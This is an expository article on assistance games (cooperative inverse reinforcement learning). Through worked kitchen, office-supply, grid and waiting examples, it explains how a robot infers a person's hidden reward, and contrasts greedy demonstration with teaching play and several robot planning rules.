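# Cooperative games between people and robots with an uncertain shared reward: greedy play and equilibrium play

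## The game: one reward, known to the person and not to the robot

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a robot working for the same reward, which only the person knows. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics use it to study how a machine should help someone whose wishes it must infer from her actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model in this form, and many papers still call the game CIRL, after its title.

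In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) describe a game in which a person and a robot prepare a meal together from bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or a tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). At each step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they end up with the dish she wants and 0 otherwise. The robot does not know which dish she wants, and she cannot tell it. Malik and colleagues include this restriction, which looks artificial for a choice between soup and a sandwich, to represent the general trouble people have in spelling out what they want.

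So the robot has to watch what the person does. If she starts with meat, it learns little about which recipe she wants, because both recipes need meat. It would learn much more if she started with tomatoes.

### The pieces of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by eight pieces, which the kitchen can illustrate.

| Piece | What it is | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | The situations the world can be in; both players see the current one | The units of each ingredient ready so far |
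| The person's actions, Aᴴ | What she can do in one step | Prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing |
| The robot's actions, Aᴿ | What the robot can do in one step; these may differ from hers | The same four |
| Transitions, T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The new units join the old ones |
| Reward parameters, Θ | The possible values of θ, the hidden quantity that fixes which outcomes are good | Sandwich or soup |
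| Shared reward, R | The number both players receive for a state, a pair of actions and a value of θ | 1 for the dish she wants, otherwise 0 |
| Prior, P₀ | A probability distribution over the starting state and θ | Nothing ready yet, and perhaps a 50% chance of each dish |
| Discount factor, γ | A number from 0 to 1 that scales down later rewards | Below 1, an early meal is worth more than a late one |

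The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions at the same time, receive the same reward, and then see each other's action. T then produces the next state, while θ stays the same throughout the game.

The robot receives the reward but cannot use it as evidence, because its choices may depend only on past states and actions. Otherwise, a single reward could reveal what the person wants.

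Later papers vary these rules. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the person move first at each step. The robot sees her action before it responds, so it can use what it learns in the same step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order in a game of many rounds, but what the person wants may change from one round to the next, and the robot does see the reward after each round.

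### Policies, beliefs and Bayes' rule

A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. The robot's policy can depend only on what has happened so far, while the person's can also depend on θ. In an example plan from Malik and colleagues, the robot prepares meat now. If the person prepares bread, the robot adds a second slice; if she prepares tomatoes, it adds more tomatoes; and if she prepares meat, it does nothing.

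Behind a plan like this stands the robot's belief, its probability distribution over θ. The belief starts at the prior, and the robot updates it by Bayes' rule after each action a of the person:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) P(θ′)

where the sum runs over all possible wishes θ′. In words, the robot multiplies the old probability of each wish by the probability that she would have acted this way if she had that wish, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

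Suppose the two dishes are equally likely at the start, and she begins with bread 80% of the time when she wants a sandwich and 30% of the time when she wants soup. If she begins with bread, the robot multiplies each dish's starting probability by the probability that she would begin with bread if she wanted that dish. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the sandwich and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the soup. The sum is 0.55, so the robot's belief in the sandwich rises from 50% to 0.40/0.55, or about 73%.

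The 80% and the 30% describe her policy, which includes what she would have done if she had wanted the other dish. If she had been equally likely to begin with bread for either dish, the same action would have left the robot's belief at 50%. If she had begun with bread only for sandwiches, the belief would have gone to 100%. The change in the robot's belief therefore depends on her entire policy as well as the action it saw, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a distinctive feature of assistance games. Since she knows the prior and has seen the same events, she can work out the robot's belief and choose an action for its effect on that belief.

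The robot usually gets the probabilities P(a | θ) from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal or nearly so. The most common model of nearly optimal behaviour is Boltzmann rationality, in which the person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to her and β measures how rational she is. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, she picks the better one half the time when β = 0, about 73% of the time when β = 1, and about 95% of the time when β = 3. The higher the β a robot assumes, the more it infers from a single choice.

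The last tool is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that cannot observe the whole state and must act on a belief about it. Malik and colleagues point out that the kitchen would be a POMDP if the person chose her actions by looking only at her recipe and the ingredients ready so far. The robot could then treat her as part of its environment, with her recipe as the hidden part of the state. It can no longer do this once she plans for its reactions, because her behaviour and the robot's plan then depend on each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still obtain a POMDP by having a single planner choose for both players.

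### Best response, equilibrium and joint optimum

A pair of policies earns an expected shared reward, discounted over time:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

where πᴴ is the person's policy, πᴿ the robot's, and the average runs over the draw of θ and everything random that follows. A best response is the policy that earns most against a fixed policy of the partner. An equilibrium is a pair of policies each of which is a best response to the other. The joint optimum is the pair with the highest J of all, the best the two could do if they could agree on their policies before she learns θ. It is always an equilibrium: a player who could gain by switching alone would raise the reward of both, and then the pair would not have been the best one. The converse fails.

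In a simplified kitchen example, a person sets out either bread or a tomato. The robot sees which one she chose, then makes either a sandwich or a soup, with the ingredients for both available. Making the dish she wants gives a reward of 1. Setting out bread takes no effort, while the effort of setting out a tomato reduces the reward by 0.3, whichever dish she wants. The prior probability that she wants a sandwich is 60%.

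In greedy play, also called expert demonstration or literal behaviour, the person does what is best for her own task as if no robot were learning from her actions. In this game, she sets out bread whichever meal she wants. In teaching, or pedagogic, play, she chooses her actions partly for what the robot will infer from them, so she sets out bread when she wants a sandwich but makes the extra effort to set out a tomato when she wants soup.

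The robot can also play in two ways. A literal robot infers θ on the assumption that the person plays greedily. To such a robot a tomato can only be a slip, and a slip is as likely with one dish in mind as with the other, so its belief stays at 60% and it makes a sandwich whatever she does. A pragmatic robot, which some papers call a pedagogic robot, assumes that she is teaching. It answers bread with a sandwich and a tomato with soup. The expected shared rewards are these:

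| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy person | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Teaching person | 0.48 | 0.88 |

The 0.88 is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.3), and no other pair of policies in this game does better. Greedy play with a literal robot yields only 0.60, but it is also an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing policy alone. If the robot always makes a sandwich, the person wastes effort by setting out a tomato. If she sets out bread whatever she wants, a sandwich is the robot's best guess.

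This is why identical payoffs do not make the problem trivial. Nobody in the cut-down kitchen has a motive to mislead, but the person's action both earns reward directly and signals what only she can see. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues put the tension between these two purposes at the core of the problem. Bread always earns more directly, but when she wants soup, the tomato is the better signal. Choosing it is worthwhile as long as the reward given up is less than the 1 that the right dish brings. The two purposes need not conflict. If setting out tomatoes earned more directly when she wanted soup, greedy play would reveal her wish with no loss of reward.

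Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also point out that the person and the robot have no common language at the start, so a tomato means soup only if both treat it that way. Searching for the best pair of policies by brute force also quickly becomes infeasible as the game grows. The cut-down kitchen has 16 pairs of deterministic policies, while by their formula a one-round game with ten possible wishes and ten actions for each player has 10²⁰.

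### Where the model comes from

Economists studied shared rewards with unequal information long before roboticists did. Radner and Marschak (1955) treated the subject in a discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems*, whose published version appeared in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1962. A team in this sense is a group whose members have common interests but control different decisions and act on different information, as the person and the robot do. A team is static if no member's action changes what another member observes. The 1962 paper includes a theorem that, for a class of static teams with smooth and strictly convex costs, a set of decision rules that no member can improve alone is also the best for the whole team. The theorem does not cover an assistance game, because the robot observes what the person did. An assistance game can have an equilibrium that neither player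 can improve alone but that is not the best for the team, such as the one stuck at 0.60.

The idea that the person's goal is hidden came from work on software assistants. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) study an assistant that sees the world and the user's actions but not her goal, which might be a dish to cook or a folder to open. Fern and colleagues had presented a first version in 2007. User and assistant take turns and share one objective, as in an assistance game. Unlike in an assistance game, the user's policy is given as part of the problem. It is a rule that assigns probabilities to her actions from the current state and her goal. The rule need not be optimal, and the assistant may have to learn it, but it does not respond to what the assistant believes. This seems a fair description of somebody who clicks through folders without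 thinking about the software, but it leaves no room for her to teach the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second decision-maker to capture her incentive to teach.

They also contrast their model with IRL, using coffee as an example. A robot that watches someone in the morning can infer that coffee is rewarding. If it then adopts the inferred reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself instead of helping the person. The assistance game removes this problem by giving the robot one permanent objective, the person's reward, which it has to learn. The other fault they find in IRL is harder to fix. In IRL the robot only watches, and it assumes the person is doing her task efficiently. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn might explain the steps or show it where the spare supplies are.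 The robot might ask about a button, or try making coffee and get it wrong. The standard IRL framework doesn't allow for any of this, whereas in the game both players act, and teaching and asking are worth doing whenever they raise the shared reward.

Economics has another well-known model of one party acting for another, the principal–agent problem. An employer (the principal) wants an employee (the agent) to raise profits, but the employee has desires of his own and the two have unequal information, so the employer must design pay that brings their interests into line. In an assistance game there is no pay to design, because the robot has no interests apart from the person's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the gap in information, because if we could characterise the correct reward function, we could program it into the machine. Within the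 game this holds by definition, since the robot's payoff is the person's reward. Anyone who applies the model has to assume that engineers can build a machine that pursues that payoff.

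## Greedy play by the person, and why it can hide what she wants

In the simplified kitchen, the robot learned nothing from a greedy person. But much of the research on learning rewards from behaviour assumes a greedy demonstrator, whom Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an expert, so it matters how much a robot can learn from one.

### What greedy play means

Take a task in which the person earns reward through her own actions. For each θ, her greedy policy πᴱ is the policy that maximises

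E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ; θ) ]

where the sum covers her own task and leaves out whatever the robot earns later. The solution is a rule πᴱ(a | s; θ), which gives her action from the state of the world and her wish. The robot's belief b appears nowhere in it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, by contrast, write her best strategy in an assistance game as πᴴ(a | s, b; θ), with the belief among its inputs. The difference suggests a test. Keep the state and her wish fixed and change what the robot believes. A greedy person acts as before, while a teaching person in the kitchen stops setting out tomatoes once the robot already expects soup.

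A greedy person chooses her actions without considering the robot's later work. She cannot benefit at the robot's expense, because the two share one reward. The standard greedy person performs her own task perfectly. A Boltzmann-rational person, who sometimes picks a worse action, is still greedy if her mistakes depend only on the actions' value for her own task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat such noisy models as variations of the expert assumption.

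In a longer task, the greedy person plans ahead. She will walk past a small reward to reach a large one, and the only consequence she overlooks is what the robot will learn from her walk. This differs from the usual meaning in computer science, where a greedy algorithm takes whatever looks best at the next step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do define the expert in their apprenticeship game as someone who maximises immediate reward on her turn, but she has only one turn in their main example, so the difference doesn't matter there.

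Ramachandran and Amir model the person in much the same way in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), an influential version of IRL. They assume that the expert tries to maximise his total reward and that his policy does not change with time or with what happened in earlier steps. The robot can then treat each action as separate evidence and multiply the probabilities. But the assumption excludes a teacher, who would move on to something else once she had made her first point.

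### Many wishes, one best action

Suppose the robot is sure that the person plays greedily and without mistakes. When it sees an action a, it can rule out every θ for which some other action would have been better. Among the values that remain, it has no reason to prefer one to another beyond what the prior already told it. Bayes' rule reduces to

P(θ | a) = P(θ) / P(Θₐ) if θ is in Θₐ, and 0 otherwise

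where Θₐ is the set of wishes for which a is the best action. If Θₐ contains a single wish, the action reveals it. If it contains every wish, as it does for bread in the simplified kitchen, the belief stays where it was. So greedy play reveals θ when different values of θ have different best actions, and it hides whatever differences between wishes make no difference to her own best action. A person with ten possible wishes and three possible actions is bound to have at least one action that serves four wishes or more, if each wish has only one best action.

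Watching her for longer usually helps, but it may not be enough to show what she wants. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which an expert keeps returning to one state. His best action there leaves him in place with probability 0.4 and moves him to each of two other states with probability 0.3. He may like the state he returns to, or he may return only because it leads to one of the others. Each of these rewards would explain his behaviour, so Ramachandran and Amir conclude that the robot needs a probability distribution over rewards. Other early IRL methods used a heuristic to choose one of the many rewards that fitted.

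One might expect a noisy person to be easier to read than a perfect one, and up to a point she is. If she is Boltzmann-rational, the frequencies of her choices show how much better she finds one action than another, whereas a perfect expert shows only which is best. But some ambiguity survives even if the robot knows her entire policy π. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a lemma describes all the rewards that fit. Without its time subscripts, the formula is

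r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and ν can be any function of the state. In effect, ν pays her a bonus for being in a state and charges her in advance for the bonus of the next one. Along any path, the bonuses and charges cancel, except for the bonus of the starting state, which she cannot influence. She therefore behaves the same way whatever ν is. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity left when the choice probabilities, the transitions and the discount factor are known.

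How much this hurts an assistance game depends on the prior and on the robot's job. If the prior contains only two recipes, ν can't be arbitrary. And the robot's uncertainty does harm only when the wishes it still considers possible call for different actions from the robot.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through such a case in an apprenticeship game. The person demonstrates during a learning phase, and the robot then acts without her in a deployment phase.

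In the example, each phase consists of one action, and the two players make office supplies. If we write (p, q) for p paperclips and q staples, the person can make (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0). The robot then makes (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0). Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, so an output (p, q) earns

θp + (1 − θ)q

The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. A person with θ = 0 cares only about staples, and one with θ = 1 only about paperclips.

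It is easiest to begin with the robot, which acts last. It will see nothing more of her behaviour, so its belief cannot change any further, and all it has to do is choose the action with the highest expected reward. Theorem 2 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues states that the robot should act as if θ were equal to its mean under the belief. The result extends a theorem of Ramachandran and Amir, whose proof is short. Once we fix a policy, the world and the policy together determine how often the robot will be in each state, whatever the reward is. The value of the policy is then a weighted sum w · R, where R lists the rewards of the states and w the discounted visits to them. Averaged over the belief, this is

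E[w · R] = w · E[R]

The policy with the highest average value is therefore the best policy for the average reward. In the office-supply game, the reward is linear in θ, so the average reward is the reward at the mean θ. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) contains the same conclusion for games in which the person demonstrates and the robot then acts. The conclusion need not hold if the robot can still watch or question her, because it might then choose an action in order to learn more about θ.

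If the robot's belief about θ has mean m, its three actions are worth 90(1 − m), 50 and 90m on average. It makes only staples when m is below 4/9, only paperclips when m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between. Suppose the robot thought that θ was either 0 or 1, with equal chances. Then m would be 0.5, and the robot would make 50 of each, because that earns 50 for certain, while 90 of one kind would earn either 90 or nothing, which is 45 on average. It would choose the mixture even though neither a person with θ = 0 nor one with θ = 1 would rank it first.

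The greedy person earns 2(1 − θ) from making two staples, 1 from making one of each, and 2θ from making two paperclips. She therefore makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three actions earn 1, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have her make one of each. When the robot sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These earn 67.5 on average, against 50 for the mixture. By the same reasoning, it answers two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and one of each with 50 of each. An IRL robot responds this way, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the best response to an expert demonstrator.

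Greedy play works well for most values of θ. But a person with θ = 0.49 makes two staples, just as a person with θ = 0 does, so the robot cannot tell them apart. It then produces 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person with θ = 0.49, when 50 paperclips and 50 staples would have been worth 50 to her.

If she knows how the robot will reply, she can do better. Her choice then determines the combined output of both players. For θ = 0.49 the rewards are as follows.

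| Her action | Robot's reply | Combined output | Her part | Robot's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0, 90) | (0, 92) | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| (1, 1) | (50, 50) | (51, 51) | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| (2, 0) | (90, 0) | (92, 0) | 0.98 | 44.10 | 45.08 |

By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 at once, and the total rises by 4.08.

Staples are worth 92(1 − θ) to her, the mixed output 51 and paperclips 92θ, and her best response for each θ is the choice that leads to the largest of these. The staples and the mixed output are worth the same at θ = 41/92 (about 0.446), and the mixed output and the paperclips are worth the same at θ = 51/92 (about 0.554). So she makes one of each when θ lies between these two values, while the greedy person does so only at θ = 0.5.

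The robot's best replies stay the same when she changes her policy. If she makes two staples, the robot now infers that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and making 90 staples is still best. If she makes one of each, it now infers that θ is near the middle, with a mean of 0.5, and making 50 of each is still best. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other, so they form an equilibrium. This example proves Theorem 3, that in some apprenticeship games the person's best response to an IRL robot is not the expert demonstration the robot expects, or br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, where br means best response. In plenty of other apprenticeship games, greedy play is the best she can do.

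Under a uniform prior, θ is exactly 0.5 with probability zero, so a robot that expects perfect greedy play never expects to see the person make one of each. Its reply to that action depends on how she breaks the tie at θ = 0.5. If the robot replied with 90 staples, she would gain nothing by leaving greedy play, and the two would be in a worse equilibrium of the same game. Adding a little noise to the robot's model of the person removes this problem. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes makes one of each for any θ, most often when θ is near 0.5 and equally often at equal distances on either side. The robot's mean estimate of θ after that action is then 0.5, so its best reply is 50 of each.

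### How much she gains on average

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the decision rules for this game but no average rewards. The averages below are calculated from those rules over all values of θ, assuming the robot responds as well as it can given what it knows.

| How the person plays | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Greedily, while the robot does not watch | 51.50 |
| One of each for the whole middle third of θ | 68.11 |
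| Greedily | 69.00 |
| One of each between 41/92 and 51/92 (equilibrium) | 69.27 |
| Greedily, while somebody tells the robot θ | 69.28 |

Moving from greedy play to the equilibrium raises the total by about 0.27, or 0.4%. Her two policies differ for only about 11% of the values of θ, and when they do differ she gains 2.5 on average. Watching a greedy person already raises the total from 51.5 to 69, and even a robot that knew θ exactly would add less than 0.3 to that. The example proves that greedy play need not be a best response, which is enough for Theorem 3, but it does not support the idea that greedy demonstrations are generally poor.

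The size of the gain depends on the numbers in the game. If the robot could make 60 of each instead of 50, greedy play would still earn 69, because the robot would still respond to two staples by making 90. The person's best response would earn 71.45, a gain of 3.5%. She gains more by supplying information that her greedy action leaves out when the robot can do more with it.

The policy in the second row of the table, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use to illustrate the mean rule, shows that the person can also teach too much. She divides the range of θ into equal thirds and assigns a different action to each. No other way of using three actions gives the robot more bits of information about θ, yet the pair earns less than under greedy play. A person with θ = 0.35 now makes one of each, and the robot responds by making 50 of each. This earns 50, while 90 staples would have earned 58.5.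 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast assistance games with research on optimal teaching, in which efficient learning is itself the objective. In an assistance game, she teaches only to the extent that it increases the pair's reward.

It is tempting to blame the person's short menu for what greedy play hides in this game. But a longer menu would not help by itself. Suppose she could divide her two units in any proportion, half a paperclip and one and a half staples, for example. Greedy play would still be all staples or all paperclips, because every paperclip costs her one staple wherever she starts from. It would be another matter if specialising brought diminishing returns. If she could choose any point on the curve p² + q² = 4, her best choice would satisfy

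p / q = θ / (1 − θ)

and the robot could work out θ exactly. With θ = 0.49, she would make about 1.39 paperclips and 1.44 staples, and no other θ would lead her to that mixture. Greedy play would then hide nothing, and she would have no reason to teach.

### Does the result depend on unequal abilities?

The person makes two items and the robot makes up to a hundred. In a report published with the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a reviewer asked whether this difference caused the result, and what would happen if both had the same abilities.

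The reviewer's suspicion is correct for the office-supply game. If both players have the robot's menu, the greedy person makes 90 staples if θ is below 4/9, 50 of each if it is between 4/9 and 5/9, and 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9. The robot can copy her, and both will have taken the best available action for every θ. Copying also works perfectly if both have her small menu. The same is true of any game where the robot makes one decision, and it is the same one she has just made, in the same situation and for the same reward. In these games, the robot doesn't need any information that her greedy action hides.

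The theorem still holds, since it needs only one example, but this shows where to look for others. The robot must face a decision that the person's own best action doesn't settle. That can happen when the two have different actions available, or when they start in different places. Suppose a landscape has a high peak and a lower one. A greedy person who starts near the high peak climbs it and stays there. A robot that can move exactly as she can, but starts beside the lower peak, must decide whether to climb it, and her path reveals little about whether it is worth climbing.

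### Demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a landscape of this sort in simulation. In the first half of the game, the person steers a robot north, south, east or west across a two-dimensional grid, starting from the middle. In the second half, the robot starts from a random position and steers itself with the same four moves, so the two players have equal abilities.

The reward of a cell depends on features, which here are smooth bumps centred on places that both players know. The parameter θ has one weight for each bump, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so some places are attractive and others unpleasant. The robot has to learn the weights, and does so by maximum-entropy IRL (Ziebart et al., 2008). This method applies Boltzmann rationality to whole paths instead of single actions. The robot looks for weights under which the expected feature counts (the amount of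 each feature collected along a path) match the counts in the demonstration.

The greedy demonstrator goes straight to the most rewarding place and stays there. In the example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues picture, the robot learns from this where the maximum is and little else. The other demonstrator, whom they call instructive, chooses her path τ by the rule

τᴴ = argmax over τ of φ(τ)ᵀθ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

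Here φ(τ) stands for the feature counts of the path, and φ(τ)ᵀθ is the reward it collects. The vector φ_θ contains the counts that the robot would expect, on average, from a person with the true θ. The last term penalises paths whose counts are far from that average. Since the robot picks the weights that reproduce the counts it has seen, a path with counts close to φ_θ will lead it towards the right weights. The number η sets how much reward she will give up to guide the robot in this way. At η = 0, the rule gives greedy play again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose η by cross-validation before the game began. In their example, the instructive path visits both highly rewarding places.

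The rule only approximates a best response. She ought to care about the robot's regret, the reward it loses because it acts on an estimate rather than the true θ. Calculating regret for every candidate path takes a lot of computation, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the distance between feature counts instead.

The experiment compared the two demonstrators on 500 randomly drawn values of θ, once with three features and once with ten. The main measure was regret. The second was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the paths likely under the estimated reward differ from those likely under the true reward. The third was the distance between the estimated and true rewards. Lower is better on all three.

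| Measure | 3 features, greedy | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, greedy | 10 features, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Divergence between likely paths | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The instructive path removes almost all of the robot's regret with three features and about three quarters of it with ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the gap especially large with ten features, but their figures barely support this. The gap in regret is 11.8 with ten features and 11.1 with three, and the gap is smaller with ten on the other two measures.

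In the bottom row, with ten features, the robot's regret is much lower after an instructive demonstration than after a greedy one, even though its estimate of the reward is nearly as far from the truth. The estimate is still wrong about many places, but apparently not about those that affect where the robot should go. Similarly, in the smaller office-supply game, the robot needs to know which of three ranges θ falls in, and knowing the exact value adds almost nothing.

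Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how rational the robot expects the person to be. The robot did best with instructive demonstrations when it expected a moderately noisy person. If it expects her to move at random, it learns nothing from any path. If it expects her to be perfect, it predicts the same path for many values of θ, so she can't show which value is hers. Between these extremes, a good but suboptimal path still counts as evidence, and she can use such paths to convey more. A designer who wants users to be able to teach the robot therefore has some reason to assume a lower β than would fit a perfect demonstrator.

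Both demonstrators were programs rather than people, and the instructive one was written with full knowledge of the robot's learning method. The reviewer who asked about unequal abilities also objected to the lack of real data. The three measures cover only what the robot learned and how well it then acted. They leave out the reward that the demonstrator gave up by leaving the best place on the grid, although her demonstration took up half the game. The table is therefore good evidence that instructive paths teach this robot better, but weaker evidence that the pair earned more in total.

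Another reviewer wondered whether the greedy demonstrator did badly only because she showed a single path. That seems likely to be part of the explanation. A greedy person who demonstrated from several starting points would sometimes end up at the lower peak, and the robot would learn about it even though she wasn't trying to teach it. In a similar setup that Cakmak and Lopes studied in 2012, a teacher picks starting points to reduce the learner's uncertainty, and an expert follows the path with the most reward from each one. The grid experiment didn't test several greedy paths, so it is hard to say how much of the gap they would close.

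Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict from their results that experienced users of such systems will give demonstrations that help the robot learn fast, and they warn designers not to count on expert behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) is more doubtful. It suggests that in complicated robotic tasks a person may find it easier to do the job nearly optimally than to teach optimally, because a teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as about the job. The rule for instructive paths supports this, since nobody steering a robot by hand will compute an average over all the paths she might have taken. But she may not need to, because people can set out to show a task instead of merely doing it, and *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes work in which IRL algorithms benefited from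 such demonstrations.

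## The robot's choice: act on the current estimate or plan to learn more

A robot can't assume that the person will teach it, so it must decide whether to act on what it believes now or wait until it knows more. This decision is easiest to study when the person's policy is fixed. She may be greedy, noisy or a practised teacher, as long as her rule for choosing actions doesn't depend on the robot's policy. She is then part of the robot's environment, and *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) shows that finding the best response to her is equivalent to solving a POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) builds on this result to train an assistant for a far larger game than any in the earlier literature.

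### Waiting before a step that cannot be undone

Suppose the person has goal A with probability 0.6 and goal B with probability 0.4. The robot can take one irreversible action, either for A or for B, which earns 1 if it matches her goal and −1 if it doesn't. It can also wait a step and watch what she does. The discount factor is 0.9.

Three robots might face this decision. A guessing robot picks the most likely θ and acts as if it were certain. An averaging robot maximises expected reward under its present belief and ignores anything it might learn later. A planning robot also takes into account how its belief will change. It solves

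V(s, b) = max over a of E[ R + γ V(s′, b′) ]

where b is its belief now and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule will give it after the person's next action.

The guessing robot acts for A at once and earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. The averaging robot does the same, because it expects that if it waits, it will face the same gamble one step later, worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The two robots would behave differently if a mistake gave a reward of −2 instead of −1. Acting for A would then be worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the averaging robot would do nothing, while the guessing robot would still act.

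With the original payoffs, the planning robot's choice depends on whether the person's next action will reveal her goal. If it will, the robot can wait a step, learn her goal and then earn 1, which is worth 0.9 now. If she will do the same thing for either goal, like the greedy person who sets out bread whichever dish she wants, waiting is worth only 0.18 and the robot should act.

Many people will fall somewhere in between. Suppose the person's next action points to her true goal with probability q. When q is above 0.6, the robot does best to pursue the goal her action points to, which earns 2q − 1 on average, so waiting for that action is worth 0.9(2q − 1). This is more than 0.2 when q is above about 0.61.

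At q = 0.6, a single hint is useless. Even a hint towards B only brings the robot's belief to 50–50, which gives it no reason to prefer B. But the robot can plan to act if the first hint points to A, and otherwise to wait for a second hint and follow that. The first hint points to A with probability 0.52. The robot's belief in A then rises to 69%, and acting is worth 0.385. If the first hint points to B, following the second earns 0.2 on average. The whole plan is worth

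0.9 × 0.52 × 0.385 + 0.81 × 0.48 × 0.2 ≈ 0.26

which beats acting at once. A robot that looked only one step ahead would miss this plan.

### Learning what matters for the decision

Shah and colleagues argue that a robot should learn and act in one process, rather than first estimate a reward and then pursue the estimate. While the person's wish is unclear, such a robot can wait, keep its options open, and ask only about what matters for its own choices. The robot in the office-supply game could do none of this because it had finished learning by the time it acted. In the kitchen game, the robot can prepare the meat that both recipes need while it watches, so it loses little or no time by waiting.

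A robot can be very uncertain about things that make no difference to its choices, which makes it hard to ask only about what matters. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food. Two policies might still be the best. Both collect the cherry and leave the pear, so the robot needs to learn only about the apple and the corn. A method that tried to learn the whole reward equally well would ask about each of the four items roughly equally often.

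A common shortcut is to reward the robot directly for becoming less uncertain. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes an objective with the extra term

λ( H(b) − E[H(b′)] )

where H is the entropy of the belief, a measure of uncertainty, and λ sets how much reward the robot will give up for information. A robot with this objective can use its influence on the person to find out what she wants, for instance by doing something to which people with different wishes would react differently. This takes much less computation than planning over every future belief, but the term takes no account of what the information is for. In the game with goals A and B, a question that settles her goal removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty. A question about which of eight equally likely colours she prefers would remove 3 bits, and a robot guided by entropy alone would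 ask about the colour. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) raises a related concern, that such a robot may spend too long exploring states it is uncertain about even when they are unlikely to reveal the person's goal.

The robot can also change the person's situation so that her own best action reveals more about the reward. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study a maze in which the robot unlocks doors and the person walks to a target that only she knows. At the start of each episode, the robot announces which doors it will open, and she plans her path around them. In some mazes the same path might be best for many possible targets, so the robot learns more from mazes where different targets require different paths. By choosing a sequence of mazes,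 it can rule out rewards that a passive observer could never tell apart. In simulated mazes and randomly generated problems, the robot learned the reward much more accurately than standard IRL did. The person's policy changes with the robot's announcement, but the robot knows the rule by which she responds, and she doesn't try to teach the robot.

### The hidden-goal model

How much of this planning does a useful assistant need? Fern and colleagues give an encouraging answer for everyday tasks. Their assistant updates its belief about the user's goal after each of her actions. For each goal g, it also computes Q_g(s, a), the value of taking action a and then helping as well as possible with g known. It then chooses the action with the highest average

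H(s, a) = Σ P(g) Q_g(s, a)

where the sum runs over the goals. This rule, called QMDP, resembles the averaging robot's but contains a different assumption about the future. The averaging robot assumes that it will never learn anything more, whereas QMDP assumes that all doubt about the goal will vanish after one step. In the game with goals A and B, where acting now is worth 0.20, the methods value waiting as follows.

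| How the robot values waiting | Her next action reveals the goal | Her next action reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging robot | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Planning robot | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| QMDP | 0.90 | 0.90 |

QMDP chooses correctly when the person's behavior is informative. When it isn't, the robot waits for information it never receives, and because its belief doesn't change, it keeps waiting at every later step. It wouldn't ask about her goal either. If a question reduced the reward by 0.1 and revealed her goal, QMDP would assign a value of 0.8 to asking and 0.9 to waiting silently.

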